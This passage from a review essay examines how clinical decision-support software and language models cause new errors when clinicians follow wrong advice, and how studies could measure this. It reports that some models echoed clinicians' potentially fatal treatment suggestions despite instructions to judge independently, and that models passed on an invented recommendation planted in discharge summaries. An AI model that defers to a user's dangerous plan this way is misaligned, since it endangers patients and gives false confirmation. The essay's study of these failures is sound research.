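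A revised version from mid-2026 covers newer models, including GPT-5.5. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of them were omissions. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the first version, from six months earlier. A simulated adviser that recommended no treatment or tests made a severe error in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the revision. Its advice was the same in both, so the increase probably comes from a change in the scoring.

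Comparing the models with doing nothing is still useful within each version, because every model did better than doing nothing. But these results only show how serious the errors in the models' advice are, because the benchmark doesn't test clinicians using the models. If a model fails to mention a blood test that the doctor was going to order anyway, the omission has no effect on the patient. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. They also warn that the percentages are not rates of harm in real care.

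The revision adds a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote management plans for six of the cases. They had GPT-5.4 for two cases, only conventional resources for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their scores, but physicians often left out appropriate actions that the model had recommended. The main score gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences. But it combines everything a physician got right and wrong into one number, and no physician answered the same case both with and without AI, so the study can't show how serious their new errors were.

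### When the clinician makes the first mistake

In Everett's trial, the language model often repeated diagnoses that the physician had typed in. A model may repeat a clinician's mistakes in the same way.

Lopez and colleagues tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, some of them set to several levels of reasoning. Each model answered first from the case alone, then again with notes from a supposed clinician and with instructions to analyse the case independently and not to copy.

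In one condition, the notes contained an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the right one. In another, the researchers removed the right diagnosis and replaced the expert's plan with steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They excluded 13 harmless steps, which left 246 that could harm the patient.

The expert's notes raised the rate at which models included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although some of that gain came from copying. The mistaken notes lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, with GPT-4o losing the most (29.8 points) and Gemini 3 Pro hardly affected.

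GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the steps that raters had judged potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. These percentages overstate how often a doctor would see such a repetition in a single conversation, because the researchers ran each case 20 times and counted a step if the model repeated it even once. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of the runs, and the average across all models and settings was 5.3%. The published percentages imply that there were only 27 potentially fatal steps, so each changes a model's result by almost four percentage points.

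Most of the models repeated the more dangerous suggestions less often than the mild ones, which limits the damage. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure or inexperienced also reduced copying. Across three models, the share of mild suggestions repeated in more than half of the runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8%. The share for potentially fatal suggestions barely changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%, though there was little room for improvement.

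The study did not test how clinicians respond to these answers. If a doctor already plans to give a dangerous drug and the model repeats the plan, giving the drug is a persistent error. It is a new error, however, if the doctor would have reconsidered without the model, perhaps after calling a colleague, but took the repeated plan as independent confirmation. To count new errors, researchers need to know what the doctor would have done without the model, as well as what the doctor first typed.

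A mistake can also pass through a model to another clinician. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries and gave them to language models. The results suggest that current safeguards don't reliably catch false claims written in ordinary clinical language. If a family doctor reads a model's summary and follows the false recommendation, the doctor might have made a new error, even though the mistake began in the hospital's notes. But the doctor might equally have followed it after reading the original discharge summary.

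### Rare deaths and average scores

Most errors are minor, so the average severity can look reassuring even when a system's errors occasionally kill someone. The table compares two invented systems using three different scores for a death, with a mild error always scored as 1.

| New errors per 10,000 patients | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 10 |
| Fatal | 0 | 1 |
| Total harm if a death scores 4 | 60 | 14 |
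| Total harm if a death scores 24 | 60 | 34 |
| Total harm if a death scores 1,000 | 60 | 1,010 |

If researchers number the WHO classes from 0 to 4, a death counts as much as four mild errors. Mean harm per patient is then 0.006 for System A and 0.0014 for System B, so System B looks more than four times safer. But few patients would accept one death to spare 50 others a nosebleed. System B has the higher mean harm only if a death counts as more than 50 mild errors.

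Choosing a score means judging how bad different harms are. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24, with no separate grade for death. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but a hospital can't use the weights to work out how many mild errors a patient would accept to avoid a severe one. Reporting the number of errors in each class lets readers apply their own weights.

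In *IatroBench* (2026), another test of language models, GPT-5.2 had a mean omission score of 1.13 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.87, with a median of 1 for both. These averages don't show how many answers were more harmful: 24% of GPT-5.2's and 15.9% of Gemini's scored 2 or more. GPT-5.2 had the lower mean score for harmful recommendations, 0.09 against 0.27, so a test of commission errors alone would have ranked it as safer, even though its omission errors were worse on average. A language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty.

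Small studies reveal little about the rarest and worst errors. In *The effect of using a large language model*, physicians assessed a model's draft replies to patients' messages. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%), mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. Allowing for chance, the true share with a risk of death could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.5%. In 10,000 drafts, that would mean between about 2 and 350 that were potentially fatal.

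## Why new errors have been studied so little

Few studies count the new errors that decision support causes in ordinary care, possibly for three reasons. Trials usually measure something else, published reports tend to leave out the answers that got worse with decision support, and hospitals don't know what their clinicians would have decided without it. There is good evidence that these conditions exist, but much less evidence that they caused the shortage of studies. To show that they did, someone would have to ask researchers why they chose their outcomes, or find out which of their proposed studies went unfunded.

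### Compliance as a measure of success

Stone (2017), in *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system*, noted that papers on decision support had focused on its benefits. Many trials count it as a benefit whenever clinicians follow the system's recommendation. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials that reported this outcome, covering about 1.2 million patients. They defined decision support as any on-screen tool designed to improve doctors' adherence to a recommended process of care, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test. In the control groups, a median of 39% of patients received the recommended care. Decision support raised that share by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

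With this outcome, the recommendation counts as right for every patient. Suppose software recommends a blood thinner to 1,000 patients, but 50 of them have had an earlier bleed that makes the drug too dangerous and is missing from their records. The table shows invented results for a trial with 1,000 such patients in each group.

| Patients who received the drug | Without the system | With the system |
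|---|---|---|
| Of the 950 who needed it | 380 | 420 |
| Of the 50 for whom it was dangerous | 10 | 30 |
| Total counted as receiving recommended care | 390 (39%) | 450 (45%) |

The trial would report an improvement of six percentage points, close to the average in the real trials. But 20 of the 60 extra prescriptions counted as improvement would be dangerous.

False warnings can inflate the result in the same way. When a trial reported how many patients received inappropriate drugs, Kwan and colleagues counted the other patients as successes. If the software's own rules determine which drugs are inappropriate, a doctor who drops a safe drug because of a false warning adds to the successes.

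Kwan and colleagues also found that improvements were 4.8 percentage points larger when systems made clinicians give a reason for rejecting a recommendation. This requirement may increase compliance both by leading clinicians to reconsider good advice they would have ignored and by discouraging them from rejecting bad advice.

Nobody knows how much of the 5.8-point improvement came from clinicians following wrong advice. It was probably very little for simple reminders, such as those about vaccines, because they are seldom wrong and seldom do much harm when they are. Kwan and colleagues also had a good reason to study compliance. They wanted to know whether the systems achieved their immediate goal of changing what clinicians do, since the effect on patients also depends on how much the recommended care improves health.

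Some trials measure that effect directly. In Kwan's review, 30 trials reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether a patient reached a blood pressure target, had a bleed or died. The median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. In the lowest quarter of results, patients did at least 0.7 percentage points worse with decision support, though chance could account for that.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, another large review, covers research published from 2015 to April 2023. It looked at medication errors and injuries from drugs as well as changes in prescribing. It found moderately strong evidence that decision support reduces errors, and weaker evidence that it reduces injuries. It notes that errors are easier to study, partly because researchers can extract them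 from the ordering system's own data. This method could hide omission errors. If researchers use the software's rules to find dangerous prescriptions, they will miss the ones the software failed to flag, as the doctor did with fluconazole and warfarin.

### How trials report errors and harm

Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for trials of artificial intelligence, researchers should describe the AI's errors and how they identified them, or explain why they did not analyse them. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against the guideline and found that only 27 (36.5%) fully followed this recommendation. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) found that error analysis was also poorly reported across 35 trials, in both protocols and published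 results.

New errors may have been studied so little because researchers are unsure what to look for. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 protocol for a review of the subject, describes poor understanding of how trials should analyse AI errors and which harms they should try to detect. Careless reporting in general doesn't explain the gap, since 65 AI trials met a median of 90% of the reporting guideline's requirements, according to *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024).

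A complete list of the AI's errors would still not show whether clinicians followed them. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, covers 11 studies, none of which reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Only two planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and those two relied mainly on questionnaires and patients' reports of side effects, which are unlikely to reveal that a doctor accepted a wrong recommendation.

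Some researchers assume that their system will do little harm. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a 2026 trial protocol, describes the AI as an additional safety measure that does not alter usual care. The researchers expect adverse events to be rare and to result from the patients' illnesses. But software that predicts cardiac arrest can save lives only if staff act on its predictions. If they give more attention to patients with high scores, they may give less to the others. Doctors who review deaths and cardiac arrests at the four hospitals can report any case in which they suspect the AI contributed to harm, which gives the trial a way to detect this.

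Another 2026 protocol, *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, shows that researchers can plan for errors. Its researchers will record a possible error whenever the AI gives no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission. An independent board will judge whether such errors point to a fault in the model, poor data or a problem in how people used the system. This should find many cases where an omission error could have occurred, but it won't show whether a nurse working without the AI would have noticed the problem.

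Thin reporting of harm also occurs in medical research outside decision support. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 reports in general medical journals from 2006 and 2007. Of these reports, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events. Researchers studying decision support may therefore have picked up this practice from medical research generally.

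### Changes hidden in the totals

Goddard found that researchers rarely reported how many answers went from right to wrong, even when their raw data contained the number. In the British mammography trial, researchers found the harm to some readers' performance only when they reanalysed the data.

Counting each type of error separately helps a little. In four of the studies of image-marking software that Goddard reviewed, readers detected more cancers but also raised more false alarms. A single accuracy score could have hidden both changes. But even separate scores are net figures, so corrected errors can still mask new ones.

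This explanation is well documented for experiments, though it applies less than it used to. Everett's trial of a language model reported how many scores fell as well as how many rose, and Rosbach's pathology study counted negative consultations directly. The explanation doesn't apply to most trials in live care, because they compare separate groups and new errors can't be counted from their data.

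### The attention to ignored alerts

Clinicians ignore most of the alerts they see, and this problem has attracted far more research than over-reliance. Before its review, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality listed the outcomes it would cover. The list included alert fatigue (clinicians stop responding because they see too many alerts) and unjustified overrides (clinicians dismiss an alert without good reason), but not over-reliance.

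The review's final ratings show the same emphasis. The reviewers rated the evidence for five unintended consequences: frequent overrides, inappropriate overrides, irrelevant alerts, alert fatigue and burnout. "Overdependence on alerts" appears only in a list of problems that an earlier review identified, with no estimate of how often it occurs.

Studies of overrides can't measure how often automation bias causes new errors. In 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed in 2020, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts, and reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate. If clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts and experts examine all 900, the experts will find the correct warnings that clinicians wrongly dismissed. But any commission errors are among the 100 accepted alerts, and omission errors occur where no alert appeared.

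Researchers are still studying ignored alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviews how they measure alert fatigue. The idea that this work has displaced research on over-reliance is conjecture, however. Trial researchers seem to have neglected both problems, since Kwan and colleagues found that only 19 of 129 trials mentioned alert fatigue.

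Studies may focus on overrides because an ignored alert looks like a failure of the system, while an accepted one looks like a success until someone checks whether the advice was right. Convenience may also play a part, since the software records each override and hospitals can easily count them. This is a less likely explanation, though, because the software can also record when a clinician accepts an alert.

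### Rare errors and the ethics of planting them

Researchers need more cases to study the failures of a better system. In Goddard's experiment, new errors occurred in about 17% of the cases with wrong advice. The table shows how many cases a study would need in order to observe 30 new errors if that share stayed the same.

| Share of advice that is wrong | New errors per 1,000 cases | Cases needed to observe 30 |
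|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the experiment | 52 | 580 |
| 5% | 9 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 170,000 |

Serious errors are rarer still. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites an estimate that 1.7% of prescriptions from US pharmacies contain an error and about 0.1% contain a clinically important one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that randomised trials can't detect differences in rare harms.

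Rarity therefore makes new errors harder to study, but existing trials have included enough patients to partly overcome this. Suppose half of the 1.2 million patients in Kwan's review were in the groups with decision support, and the systems gave a wrong recommendation for one in 1,000 of them. Clinicians would have received about 600 wrong recommendations, enough to study how they responded if someone had identified which ones were wrong.

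Researchers can find wrong advice with less work by checking only one kind of output, as Bogun and colleagues did with atrial fibrillation labels. But to find omission errors, they have to search the cases the system did not flag, which are usually far more numerous. The rarity of wrong advice therefore better explains the lack of studies on omission errors than on commission errors.

In experiments, researchers study new errors by planting wrong advice in the software's output. Doing this in live care could injure patients who have nothing to gain from it, so an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse unless someone could stop every planted error before it reached the patient. This explains why researchers plant errors in simulations and not on hospital wards. It doesn't explain why so few studies have followed the errors that software already makes, since that requires no planted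 advice.

### Missing records of unaided decisions

A doctor in ordinary practice usually records one decision, made after the software has either given advice or given none. As in the heart tracing studies, the record doesn't show what the doctor would have decided without the software.

The most basic obstacle is that a hospital could store every alert, click and prescription for ten years and still know only the upper limit on the number of new errors.

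Hospitals could check what happened to patients after clinicians accepted or rejected an alert, but few studies do this. Of the 28 studies of drug allergy alerts reviewed by Luri and colleagues, only four analysed the clinical consequences of overriding an alert, according to a summary by the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Poly's review found that injuries from drugs were more common after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones, so it is possible to connect alert records with outcomes. Both reviews concern rejected alerts. Because research has concentrated on these, studies linking accepted wrong advice to injuries are presumably even rarer.

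### What incident reports miss

Hospitals also learn about errors from staff reports. A report will reveal an omission error with fluconazole and warfarin only if someone notices the bleeding, traces it to the prescription, realises that the software should have given a warning, and writes this down. If each step happened half the time, about 6% of the injuries would lead to a report that mentions the software. If the patient never bled, probably no one would file a report.

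Incident reports can reveal little about errors involving AI. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two chat tools that the US Department of Veterans Affairs provides to its staff. The inspectors searched the department's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none.

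The tools may have caused errors that were not recorded as involving AI. The reporting form had no category for AI, and the official responsible for AI at the department's patient safety centre said that a safety manager might classify an incident by its outcome without identifying the AI's role. The department also could not tell which medical records staff had written with AI. The inspectors cite a separate study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

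The search is weaker evidence about decision support than about incident reporting, because most of the clinical prompts (instructions for the chat tools) that staff had shared were not requests for advice. Of the 79 in their internal library, 56 were for writing notes and 17 for summarising care. But a summary that leaves out an allergy could still lead to a dangerous prescription.

Even if staff had reported ten AI errors, the department could not have calculated an error rate, because it could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools. The VA Office of Inspector General counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on an online discussion site about one of the tools, but that count includes visitors whether or not they used the tool to treat patients.

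The department now plans to add an AI category to its reporting system and train staff to recognise AI-related incidents. This should produce more reports, but an increase would be hard to interpret because it could come from more errors, more use of AI or better recognition.

### Reports to the US device regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, including software. Manufacturers must report certain problems, but reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (2021) warns that the database can't show how common any type of event is, because many events may go unreported.

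The reports are also very unevenly distributed across devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and two products accounted for the vast majority. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) looked at 691 devices and found reports for only 36. Of the 489 events reported, 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death. The other 655 devices may have been safe or little used, or their problems may have gone unreported.

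These totals are a poor measure of user error. The same study found that manufacturers had named user error as a potential risk for only 30 of the 691 devices (4.3%). That figure counts risks that manufacturers disclosed, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians made such errors.

An error caused by automation bias is also difficult to classify. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorted reports into 27 categories of device problem, one of which covers software. But a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it may have used a working product as instructed. If the manufacturer had stated that the software misses some tumours, the radiologist and the manufacturer might both see nothing to report.

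Reports can still show that harm is possible. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm and another 4% described near misses. These are percentages of reports, not of the times clinicians used the devices. People are probably more likely to report an injury than a harmless error, so the 16% could greatly overstate how often such errors cause harm. The paper concludes that the literature has no single estimate of AI-related harm based on a count of uses.

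### An experiment recorded as an incident

Registers can also include harm that never happened. *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, a 2026 entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which doctors treated imaginary patients who had an invented disease. The entry classes the study as an incident, lists the harm as physical injury, and states that the use of AI had directly or indirectly harmed patients. It does not mention that the patients were imaginary.

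The summary and the reasoning are labeled "AI generated", and the OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. One wrong classification doesn't show how reliable the other entries are. But anyone counting the monitor's medical incidents to estimate harm would include this one, while a search of the Veterans Affairs reports would have produced a count of zero. Neither count would measure how often new errors injure patients.

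### Whether the gap is overstated

The research is growing quickly. Ko and colleagues cite a review that found only five published trials of language models in healthcare as of late 2024. Their own search, which ended in April 2026 and covered generative AI more broadly, found 73 trials with a total of 24,150 participants.

However, most of these trials were not designed to measure automation bias. Some tested tools for patients and the general public, mental health programmes, or software that writes clinical notes. Half had 100 participants or fewer, too few to learn much about rare errors. The research gap has narrowed most for written cases and stored images, where researchers can deliberately include wrong advice and know the right answer.

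A stronger objection is that patients need to know whether they will do better with decision support than without it. In one emergency department study included in the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's review, decision support was switched on and off, and injuries from drugs fell from 7.1% to 3.4% when it was on. If that result is reliable, it suggests that new errors did not outweigh the benefit there, and a patient has good reason to prefer the department with the software, even if the software caused a few of the remaining injuries.

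But the net benefit to patients is uncertain. When researchers pooled two randomised trials of ordering systems with decision support, the result was compatible with anything from a 96% reduction in the odds of a drug injury to a 50% increase. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's reviewers say that evidence on benefits and harms generally comes from different studies in different settings, so nobody can subtract one from the other. They recommend measuring both in the same study. Researchers who care only about the net effect therefore need much of the same evidence as those who want to count new errors, though not the clinician's unaided answer.

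## Studies that would establish frequency and severity

Two large studies in Kenya have tested decision support on real patients, but neither recorded what the clinicians would have decided alone. Both tested AI Consult, which uses the language model GPT-4o. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic records. The software reads what the clinician types, then shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

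### The 2025 study of AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. Penda gave the decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and employed several of the authors.

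The published figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. This is a net difference, so new diagnostic errors could have occurred in anywhere from 0% to 29% of visits. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the reductions may be inflated because the error rate without the tool was unusually high and the measure of diagnostic error was nonstandard. Agreement between physicians who rated the same visit was also low (kappa 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors).

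Penda also reviewed 12 safety reports from the study period and found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but in three the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Korom and colleagues say the tool did not change the course of these visits, but they can't know that without knowing what the clinician would have decided unaided. A clinician who saw no warning might have skipped a check.

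There were many opportunities for such omission errors, because the panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, or would have been green if the clinician had been able to see it.

Penda encouraged clinicians to act on the alerts. It tracked how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert unresolved and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended this way fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. Korom and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of success, and most of the alerts were probably right. But the ranking also gave clinicians a reason to accept a wrong alert.

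### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested how a later version of the tool affected patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, receiving an inappropriate prescription and dying.

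Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference was significant. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic treating 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9% of the others.

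This trial did not count new errors either. Six family physicians, who did not see the tool's advice, decided which cases were treatment failures. This kept their judgement fair but prevented them from connecting a failure to a wrong recommendation. A separate review found no serious adverse event caused by the tool.

The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Wrong red alerts could therefore have caused at most 42 new errors per 1,000 alerts. The real number is probably much lower, because clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000. Reviewing red alerts can't reveal omission errors.

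### Why patient outcomes are not enough

Suppose researchers wanted to know whether a difference between 2.2% and 2.0% was real. The usual formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0215 + 0.0196) / 0.002² ≈ 80,600

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The trial had about 4,700 patients per group because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%.

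The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The number therefore has to be multiplied by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

The trial's plan assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of 0.0056 between the outcomes of patients who share a clinician. With that correlation, researchers would need about 121,000 patients per group and 2,700 clinicians in all. Following the original 103 clinicians for longer would not be enough, because about 50 clinicians per group can never provide more information than roughly 9,000 independent patients, however many patients each clinician sees.

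Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer than treatment failures. Detecting a modest effect on them could take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Even a trial of that size would measure only the net effect on patient outcomes. To find rare new errors, researchers also have to examine the advice and the decisions that followed it.

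### Auditing logged advice

The simplest design uses existing records. The software stores each piece of advice and what the clinician entered before and after it. Researchers draw a random sample, and independent experts judge whether the advice was right, whether the clinician followed it and how much harm could result. The audit gives the rate of wrong advice and an upper limit on new errors.

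An audit of an earlier version of AI Consult comes close to this. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians typed their notes and then clicked a button for advice. Kenyan physicians judged the advice harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%). They thought that clinicians had adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, a combined rate of about 46 per 1,000 consultations. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

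Not all of the 67 cases were new errors. The researchers rechecked the advice rated as a major safety concern and found that most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Many of these were probably persistent errors.

This may also explain why clinicians seemed to adopt 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Advice that agrees with the clinician's plan looks "adopted" even if the clinician changes nothing. The notes from before the advice still exist, so researchers could use them to separate the new errors from the persistent ones in the 67 cases.

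An audit also has to sample cases in which nothing seemed to happen, since these contain the omission errors. Suppose a hospital logs 100,000 uses, and clinicians changed their plans after the advice in 10,000 of them. Experts review 1,000 random cases with changed plans and find 20 errors that followed wrong advice. They also review 1,000 random cases with unchanged plans and find five problems that both the software and the clinician missed.

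Scaled up, that is 200 errors among the changed plans and 450 among the unchanged ones, or 6.5 possible new errors per 1,000 uses. Dividing the 25 errors by the 2,000 reviewed cases would give 12.5 per 1,000, almost twice as many, because the sample contains far too many changed plans. The figure of 450 is very uncertain because it is based on only five cases. The true rate could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,170 missed problems per 100,000 unchanged cases, or roughly 150 to 1,050 missed problems in this hospital.

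The main bias comes from judging care by reading the notes instead of examining the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians who read the notes found that the share of care plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after the advice. Physicians who had examined the same patients found a fall of only about four points, which could be due to chance.

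The academic physicians may have known more about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure, where most of the disagreement seemed to arise. But the advice may also have improved the notes more than the care. Korom's panel also rated visits from written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes.

An audit adds no risk for patients, but reviewers may discover that someone is still taking a dangerous drug. So they need to review cases promptly and have a way to contact the clinic, even if the records have no names.

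### Recording a decision before the advice appears

An audit can't fill in all four cells of the table of new, corrected, persistent and retained answers without a record of what the clinician would have done alone. The Nigerian study recorded this for 660 real patients. Health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then read the model's advice and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the patient without using either plan, so wrong advice could not affect anyone's care. The physician later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

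Health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients. In about half of cases, the physician expected both plans to do equal harm. The physician preferred the original plan in 14% to 26% of cases, depending on the measure, and the revised plan only slightly more often. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

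These results suggest that many plans got worse after the advice. But they don't give a rate of new errors, because a plan can get slightly worse without containing a new error. The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, and might have been more careful otherwise.

Abaluck and colleagues also looked for problems that nobody had flagged by offering tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. In 10.0% of the patients in the anaemia analysis, the test was abnormal but the health worker's first plan had not included an anaemia test. After the advice, the figure was 9.8%. Independent tests like these are expensive, but they can find omissions that neither the software nor the clinician's notes reveal.

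In ordinary care, the software could select 5% of cases at random and ask the clinician to enter a decision before it shows any advice. Experts would then mark the decisions made before and after the advice, without knowing which came first. This would yield all four cells and the switching rate.

At the rate estimated from Goddard's experiment, researchers would need about 3,500 of these early decisions to observe 30 new errors with software that is wrong 5% of the time. If they collected early decisions in 5% of cases, they would need 70,000 uses of the software. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could reach that number in about nine weeks if clinicians used the tool at every visit.

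The main bias is that clinicians may rely less on advice after committing to an answer. Researchers can check for this because the software randomly picks the cases in which clinicians answer first. If clinicians make fewer final errors after wrong advice in those cases than in the others, answering first probably prevented some errors, so the study has probably undercounted new errors.

The order in which experts see the decisions can also affect the result. In the Nigerian study, physicians tended to judge the first plan they saw more harshly. In the early weeks, a software fault always showed them the original plan first, so the researchers excluded visits from those weeks from the comparison.

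It would be unethical to make a clinician fill in a form before seeing an alert when the patient has stopped breathing. Studies that use such a form would have to exclude emergencies, so their results would not apply to emergency care.

### Delaying or withholding advice at random

Researchers can avoid asking for two decisions by withholding the advice in some cases. They may do this only when experts are uncertain whether patients do better with the advice, a condition called equipoise. A new tool that suggests diagnoses might meet this condition, but a well-tested warning about a severe drug allergy would not.

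Penda already has the software for such a study. In the 2025 study, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, producing and storing alerts that they couldn't see. Experts could find the cases with wrong advice in both groups and compare what the clinicians did. Suppose they find 500 such cases in each group, and clinicians make the wrong decision in 200 when the advice is hidden and 260 when it is visible. The wrong advice has caused a net 60 errors, or 12 for every 100 cases. If 5% of all advice is wrong, that is at least six new errors per 1,000 uses.

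Researchers should compare only the first advice in each visit, because the clinician's response to it affects what the software shows next. They also have to decide whether to randomise patients or clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians because they thought a clinician couldn't realistically switch between working with and without the tool. A clinician who has used it for months may remember its advice or be out of practice at working alone.

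If researchers randomise patients, the screen must state clearly when the tool is off. Otherwise, the clinician may assume that the tool has checked the patient and found no problem. Jabbour's trial of withheld predictions suggests that even a clear message may not be enough.

Hiding a tool's advice from clinicians is ethically difficult because the advice may be right. During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who could not see the tool's advice. The tool, running in shadow mode, had raised several red alerts that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged that the clinician might have prevented the death if they had seen and followed the alerts.

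Delaying the advice is safer than withholding it. The software could wait until the clinician signs an order, then show any serious alert before the order reaches the patient. This would record an unaided decision and still give the clinician a chance to correct it. But clinicians who learn that a late alert will catch their mistakes may check less carefully before signing.

### Simulations with few planted errors

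Some wrong advice is too dangerous to study in live care, but researchers can study it with simulated patients. These simulations would need far fewer planted errors than most past experiments had. Clinicians would work through hundreds of cases over several weeks, with only 1% of the advice wrong and their usual records and reference sources available.

Such studies would be large. If the advice were wrong in 1% of cases, a clinician who completed 200 cases would see only two pieces of wrong advice, so collecting 300 responses to wrong advice would take 150 clinicians and 30,000 completed cases. At the 30% error rate in Goddard's experiment, it would take only 1,000 cases.

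Researchers could reduce the cost of these studies by assigning clinicians to systems with error rates of 1%, 5% or 30% and showing every group the same wrong advice. If clinicians accept about the same share of that advice at all three rates, the results of earlier experiments will be easier to apply to ordinary care. If they accept much more of it at 1%, those experiments have underestimated how often clinicians follow a reliable system's mistakes. Researchers would also need a comparison group without advice to estimate how many of the errors are new.

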